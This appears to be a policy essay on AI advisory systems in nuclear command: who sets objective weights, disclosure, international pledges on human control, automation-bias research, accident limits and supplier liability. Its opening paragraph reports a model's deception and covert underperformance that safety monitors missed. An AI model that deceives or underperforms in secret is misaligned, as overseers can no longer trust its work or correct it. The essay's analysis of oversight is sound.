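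Tests still catch some faults in time. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI cancelled a release after its own testing found problems with deception and with staying inside the limits that users set. But OpenAI's monitors hadn't flagged the covert underperformance, which researchers first noticed through ordinary work, when a project stalled for days and then moved quickly with a different model. A nuclear adviser would get little such use, and in a crisis nobody would have days to try another model. The nearest substitute is probably for planning staff to use the system for routine work whose results they need and can check, and to give the same tasks to a second model.

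Even testing the system in exercises wouldn't reveal a good that nobody had thought to name, because the people who wrote them and checked the results would have left it out too.

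## Who sets the weights and who answers for them

Who writes an objective matters a great deal when the same people also write its tests. A survival weight sets how much danger a country will accept to protect its territory, its allies and its credibility. Engineers can calculate the consequences of a given weight, but they cannot measure which weight is right, so choosing one is a political decision even when a programmer makes it.

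### Who could choose the numbers

In the United States, the president issues written guidance on nuclear use, the Secretary of Defense makes it more detailed, and Strategic Command turns it into war plans. A weight could enter at any of these levels, but it would probably enter near the bottom, because presidents approve general aims and seldom see the calculations. For instance, the deputy director of the targeting staff decided to cancel the research on fire damage.

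An elected president with sole authority over nuclear use has the best claim to set the weights, but "3 for survival and 5 for reciprocity" would mean little to most presidents. Staff could instead describe a dozen hypothetical crises, ask which response the president wants in each, and work out the weights from the answers. They would need to ask in more than one way, because people in the road-safety experiment made different trade-offs when choosing between options than when filling in a blank. Staff should also show the president what else the system would recommend with those weights. A president who favoured firmness in all twelve cases might be alarmed to learn that the system would also recommend a nuclear strike on a warning that is 90 percent certain.

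A military command knows the forces best, but its superiors judge it largely on whether it can destroy its targets, so it has little incentive to give weight to restraint. Congress is slow and bad at adjusting classified numbers, but it can write a one-sentence limit that outlasts a president. US law already requires the president to report changes in nuclear employment strategy to Congress, and lawmakers could require those reports to include any weights. A contractor has no mandate, but by default it makes any choice the government leaves unspecified. The most defensible arrangement would probably have Congress write the hard limits, the president approve the weights, and the command estimate what each response would do.

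### Changing a weight during a crisis

An adviser program is useful in a crisis partly because the leader's fear doesn't affect its advice. That advantage disappears if an aide can raise the reciprocity weight from 1 to 5 while four missiles seem to be in flight. The leader would then see advice that matched his own view, and might not know that someone had just changed the weight to produce it.

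Freezing the weights has its own drawback, because a president may have set them with a very different crisis in mind. A freeze also cannot bind a president, who may order a strike whatever the program recommends. It can only protect the independence of the advice. A workable rule might require a second official to agree to any change and the program to display the rankings under the old and new weights side by side. This would take seconds. A stricter version would apply changes at once if they made nuclear use less likely and delay all others by a day.

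Succession is harder. If the president dies in the first attack, a successor inherits weights that he or she may never have seen.

### Publishing the weights or hiding them

If the weights are published, citizens can object to them, and a rival could see that the program isn't built for a first strike. But the rival can also work out how large a concession it can extract by raising the risk of war. Keeping the weights secret prevents that, but then nobody outside a small circle can find mistakes in them.

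Publishing the weights would also reassure a rival less than it might seem, because the rival can't confirm that the system uses them. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House, says in ChinaTalk that how each country is bringing AI into its military is a well-kept secret.

A hash function turns any file into a short fingerprint, so a government could publish the fingerprint of its weights while keeping the weights secret. Inspectors who later obtained the file could recompute the fingerprint and confirm that nobody had altered the weights after an incident. The government would first have to add a long random string to the file. Without it, two whole-number weights between 1 and 1,000 would allow only a million combinations, and an ordinary computer could fingerprint them all in about a second to find the match. A matching fingerprint would show that the file hadn't changed,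 but not that the program had used it or that the weights were any good.

Governments could also publish the list of goods that the objective counts, the hard limits and the office responsible, but show the numbers only to cleared inspectors and members of Congress. Publishing the limits also carries some risk. A rival that knew about a ban on recommending strikes based on a single sensor might jam the second sensor, although that would gain it little against a country whose submarines can retaliate later.

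### What governments have promised so far

No treaty governs AI in nuclear command as of December 2026. The existing measures are national pledges, a sentence endorsed by both the United States and China, a US statute and a UN resolution. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects statements from all nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea.

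| Text | Kind | What humans are to control |
|---|---|---|
| US–China statement, November 2024 | Political statement | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| US report to the 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty conference | National pledge | Informing and executing the President's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| France and Britain, 2022 | Joint pledge with the United States | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
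| Russia, 2026 | National pledge | Human judgement is to be decisive in the nuclear field |
| China, November 2025 | White paper | All relevant weapons systems, with humans ultimately responsible |
| India, February 2026 | Official statement | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
| Pakistan, on a 2024 UN resolution | Official statement | Decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| Section 1638, US defence act for 2025 | Statute | Execution of the President's decisions |
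| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Non-binding resolution | The whole command and control system |

The American, British and French pledges cover advice as well as launch because they use the word "informing". But an officer who read an adviser program's ranking aloud to the president would arguably keep a human in the loop, whatever the weights behind the ranking. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of "human in the loop" doesn't settle whether that would count, because it concerns weapons that need a person to select and authorise specific targets rather than programs that give advice.

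Congress used narrower wording. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". The section does not mention informing those decisions, and it creates no duty to test or report anything. It also supports AI that makes planning more efficient. In *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, the advocacy group Encode, which says it helped to develop the provision, describes it as keeping human judgement over critical decisions. That is a fair account of the provision's purpose, though the wording is weaker than the description suggests.

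The US–China text is narrower still. Vaddi considers the appearance of the same sentence in two accounts of a meeting a diplomatic win, but he wouldn't call it an agreement. Russia has objected to including terms such as "meaningful human control", "traceability" and "explainability" in international agreements because international law doesn't define them clearly. The last two would matter a good deal to an inspector of weights. The complaint has some basis, since the Stockholm research institute SIPRI (2026) notes that academics still debate what meaningful human control is. In an earlier paper, SIPRI (2025) found limited clarity about national positions despite widespread discussion of human control.

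*Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2025) comes closest to covering an AI adviser. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight over the whole command system and urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies for maintaining them. It asked states to share details voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security", an exception that would let them withhold every weight. The Assembly also named automation bias as a danger, but only as something that affects training data and algorithm design, and it did not address the person who accepts bad advice.

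In committee, 118 states voted for the resolution, 9 voted against and 44 abstained, according to the United Nations. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea were among the opponents. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, notes that every nuclear-weapon state opposed the text or abstained, but thinks the resolution created a useful forum. India used the forum in October 2026 to repeat that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

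The Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, mainly because of a dispute over Iran, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026). Agreement would not have helped much on this point, because negotiators had already dropped the language on AI in nuclear command. InDepthNews reported that Russia alone had opposed that language in earlier drafts. The final draft would have provided for face-to-face discussion of the nuclear states' national reports at the next conference, in 2031, where someone could have asked the United States what "informing" requires.

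On 4 December the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine of those states had boycotted the meeting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026). A US Senate panel approved new rules on AI and autonomous weapons in mid-2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). But Congress had still not passed the 2027 defence act by mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

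The texts in the table all concern who decides or who oversees the systems, but none limits the values an advisory system may use or requires a government to write down the values its own system uses.

### Whether a person in the loop is enough

Some analysts think leaving the decision to a human is a sufficient safeguard. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that political leaders are too confident in their own judgement to hand a launch decision to a machine or blindly follow its advice against that judgement. It cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. The argument is persuasive about delegation but weaker about advice, because a leader with fifteen minutes and a confusing radar picture may not have formed a judgement to weigh against the machine's advice.

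Experiments on automation bias suggest that operators could miss events that a computer aid misses and follow the aid when it is wrong. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. All the students had instruments that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without it. When the instruments contradicted the aid's recommendation, students followed the aid about 65 percent of the time.

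Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions from what they thought was an AI system. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the 40 test scans. Very experienced radiologists classified 82 percent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 percent. A president, who has never handled a real nuclear attack, is closer to the inexperienced group.

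Other advisers in the conference may not correct the error either. *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 2001) found that two-person crews made about as many of these mistakes as pilots working alone.

The effect isn't universal. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants followed an algorithm's advice no more than a human expert's. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 people in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from an AI or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it, while those with a little knowledge relied on it too much. That over-reliance levelled off as knowledge grew.

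None of these people faced a nuclear attack, but the results are still evidence against treating human approval as an independent check. The Dutch findings suggest that the problem may be deference to any confident adviser, human or software, but software can give everyone in the room the same wrong advice at once.

### A numerical limit on accidental launch

Because "human in the loop" is so hard to define, Alice Saltini and Yanliang Pan's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (War on the Rocks, 2024) proposes that states instead commit to limiting the probability of an accidental launch, as civil nuclear regulators limit the probability of a reactor accident. American regulators, for example, aim for less than one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. A government could adopt such a limit without revealing its weights, and the limit would apply equally to software, people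 and any mixture of the two.

The Pentagon already has numerical limits like this for the weapons themselves. Since 1968, its designers have had to keep the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident such as a fire or crash.

Applying a limit to the command system shows how much it would demand of the leader. Let f be the number of false alarms a year, a the chance that the adviser wrongly recommends a launch during one, and h the chance that the leader follows that wrong advice. The yearly chance of an accidental launch by this route is roughly

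f × a × h.

At the rate of 1979 and 1980, f is about 7.3. If a is one in 1,000 and the limit on risk is one in 10,000 a year, h can be at most 1.4 percent. If the leader followed wrong advice half the time, which would not be unusual in the experiments above, the risk would be about 36 times the limit.

About 3,000 independent exercises without a wrong recommendation would show that a is below one in 1,000, provided the exercises resembled real alarms. Showing that h is below 1.4 percent would take about 220 trials in which a leader rejected wrong advice every time. No government could run these trials, because they would need real leaders who didn't know they were in a drill. With one false alarm a year, the leader could follow wrong advice up to 10 percent of the time. That limit is easier to meet but still very hard to demonstrate.

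The reactor figure is probably too lax for accidental launches. If nine nuclear-armed states each had a one in 10,000 chance of an accidental launch each year, the chance of at least one over fifty years would be about 4 percent. A launch could also kill far more people than a damaged reactor.

A limit on accidents also doesn't cover deliberate launches. A program whose weights favoured a first strike based on accurate information could meet the limit. So could a program that always recommended waiting, which is why nuclear planners have traditionally wanted weapons that always work when ordered and never otherwise. The limit would be most useful alongside written weights, as a check on how the whole system behaves.

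### Outside testing and a record of changes

After its February 2026 roundtable of more than 60 specialists, the Federation of American Scientists proposed more conventional remedies, including tests designed for nuclear uses. These would cover false alarms, deliberate manipulation and how well people and software perform together. Participants doubted that ordinary procurement tests would be enough, because AI models can be very good at one task and unexpectedly poor at a similar one. They also noted that developers know little about nuclear operations and policymakers know little about the models. A credible tester would need to understand both and have no stake in the contract.

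The Federation also proposes "firebreaks" against function creep, meaning that a tool approved for one job would need new review, testing and authorisation before anyone used it for a more sensitive one. This would address Austin Long's worry about a presidential handbook that grows by reasonable steps into a program that recommends attacks. One such step could be as small as a software update that adds a button for sorting the options, which would turn a display of consequences into a ranking.

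A log would support both remedies. For each exercise or alert, it should record the weights, inputs, estimated probabilities, model version and ranking in a store that the operators can't edit. If the adviser includes a language model, the log should also keep the text it writes. Recording where each input came from would be just as important. In the case of the Chinese cargo ship, a chatbot's false conclusion went up the chain looking like an ordinary report. Agahi warns about poorly verified intelligence with a far worse case, the US strike of 28 February 2026 on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people.

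People tend to read logs only after something has gone wrong. To find faults before anyone dies, somebody would have to review the log of every exercise and false alarm and report the findings to people who could change the system.

In a paper for the roundtable, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment would extend the checks to staff. The United States already vets people who work with nuclear weapons for reliability, and he thinks this vetting needs to take account of AI because some people's behaviour has changed after long interactions with chatbots.

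### Showing consequences without ranking them

A system that does not rank options seems to avoid the problem of weights, and some evidence from aviation supports this approach. In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested how pilots in a simulator handled ice building up on the aircraft. One display showed where the ice was, and another showed what to do about it. Both displays helped when the information was accurate, but inaccurate information left pilots worse off than having no aid, especially when the display gave instructions. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

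In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026), Robert Peters, who directs a national security centre at the Heritage Foundation, proposes something similar for war planning. He imagines an AI model of Chinese decision-making that forecasts how Beijing would react if the United States destroyed a naval base on Hainan with conventional weapons. The hypothetical forecast gives a 68 percent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases, 20 percent of no response, 10 percent of a nuclear strike on the base in Guam and 2 percent of one on Hawaii. The planner then has to decide whether the attack is worth a 12 percent risk of nuclear retaliation.

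His second example is harder to keep free of weights. After a Chinese nuclear strike, a commander asks which reply is most likely to end the conflict and which is most likely to bring on a full-scale nuclear response. Say that reply A has a 60 percent chance of ending the conflict and a 5 percent chance of leading to all-out war, while reply B has a 45 percent chance and a 1 percent chance. Otherwise the conflict drags on, which has a 35 percent chance under A and a 54 percent chance under B. If an all-out war is W times as bad as a conflict that drags on, A is better only when

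W < (0.54 − 0.35) / (0.05 − 0.01) = 4.75.

A program could show the commander this figure without recommending either reply. A commander who chose A would then be knowingly accepting that all-out war is less than five times as bad as a conflict that drags on. Few people would say that aloud, and some might choose differently after seeing the figure. This seems better than having the program rank the replies, because it shows commanders the weight implied by their own choice instead of supplying one for them.

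A display of possible replies and their consequences can't remove every hidden judgement, because someone chooses which ones appear. A display that left out fire would mislead a leader as badly as a formula that omitted it. Too many figures could also overload a leader with only fifteen minutes to decide. One compromise is to make the leader state a provisional choice before seeing any ranking. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs of this type with 199 participants in *To Trust or to Think* and found that they reduced overreliance on AI. But people liked the most effective designs least, so it may be hard to persuade a president to use one.

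### Limited use or exclusion

Peters would never give AI the authority to choose targets or courses of action, and he wants its forecasts to be a "single input" among others. He argues that if models can predict an enemy's reactions better than people can, it is irresponsible not to use them. Nobody can check whether they can do so in nuclear war, because there is no record of such reactions, and a figure such as 68 percent looks far more precise than the evidence behind it could be. Elbaum and Panter think calls for restrictions are premature and rely instead on prompts that curb escalation, but their experiment didn't involve a leader taking the advice.

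International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War says in a statement that the nine nuclear-armed states must not integrate AI into nuclear command and control at all. The Arms Control Association's August editorial calls for somewhat less, namely a formal and ideally binding commitment to human control, plus technical talks on automated firebreaks. Participants in the Federation's roundtable thought that using AI to support leaders' decisions could pose extreme risks, but that other uses, such as maintenance, were much safer.

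Full exclusion is simple, and it would stop the gradual creep towards ranking. But machine learning already sorts images for targeting, and banning it from early warning would remove tools that might catch a faulty sensor. A ban on ranking nuclear options during a crisis would be narrower and easier to inspect. It would still allow Peters's forecasts in peacetime planning, where staff have days to challenge them. Such a ban would have to settle whether it covers his second example, a commander choosing a reply in the middle of a nuclear war.

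### The supplier's share of the responsibility

A private company will probably have trained any language model in such a system, so people whom no voter chose will have set some of its weights. A dispute in February 2026 showed how unsettled their role is. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its limits on using the model for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon set a deadline and then moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. The Federation of American Scientists treats the case as a lesson about what happens when government and industry disagree.

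Both sides had a reasonable point. A company shouldn't hold a veto over national defence, but it may know better than its customer where its model is unreliable. Neither of the contested limits concerned what a model should value when it gives advice, so the survival weight would still have been set somewhere in training, whichever side won. If AI companies adopted the red lines against AI launch authority that the Federation's roundtable suggested, those wouldn't address the weight either.

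In its contract, the government could require a fixed model version, advance notice of retraining, and access to the training rewards that bear on conflict and risk. Otherwise, a routine update could change the system's advice without anyone in the government having decided to change it.

Under American law, writing the weights down would also tend to move responsibility from the company to the officials, which is probably where it belongs. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), which arose from a Marine helicopter crash, the Supreme Court held that a military contractor can escape liability for a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned of dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. Weights that officials had written and approved would look much more like a precise specification than a tendency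 learned from training data would. This shift matters mainly for near misses and conventional operations, since a lawsuit would do little good after a nuclear war.

Congress could still question the supplier, but that may be getting harder. In late 2026 President Trump directed federal contractors to notify the White House of congressional requests for information about their work and to handle those requests jointly with it, as Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF* noted.

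Russia and China both say that humans bear the responsibility for using force. This is right about whoever gives the order, but it can let everyone earlier in the process avoid responsibility. Madeleine Elish (2019) calls the result a moral crumple zone, in which the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a system that others designed. A simple countermeasure would be to record next to each weight which official approved it, when and why. In a second study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people made fewer automation errors when they expected to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. The participants used an automated aid, and nobody seems to have tested whether the same pressure improves the work of people who set an aid's objectives.
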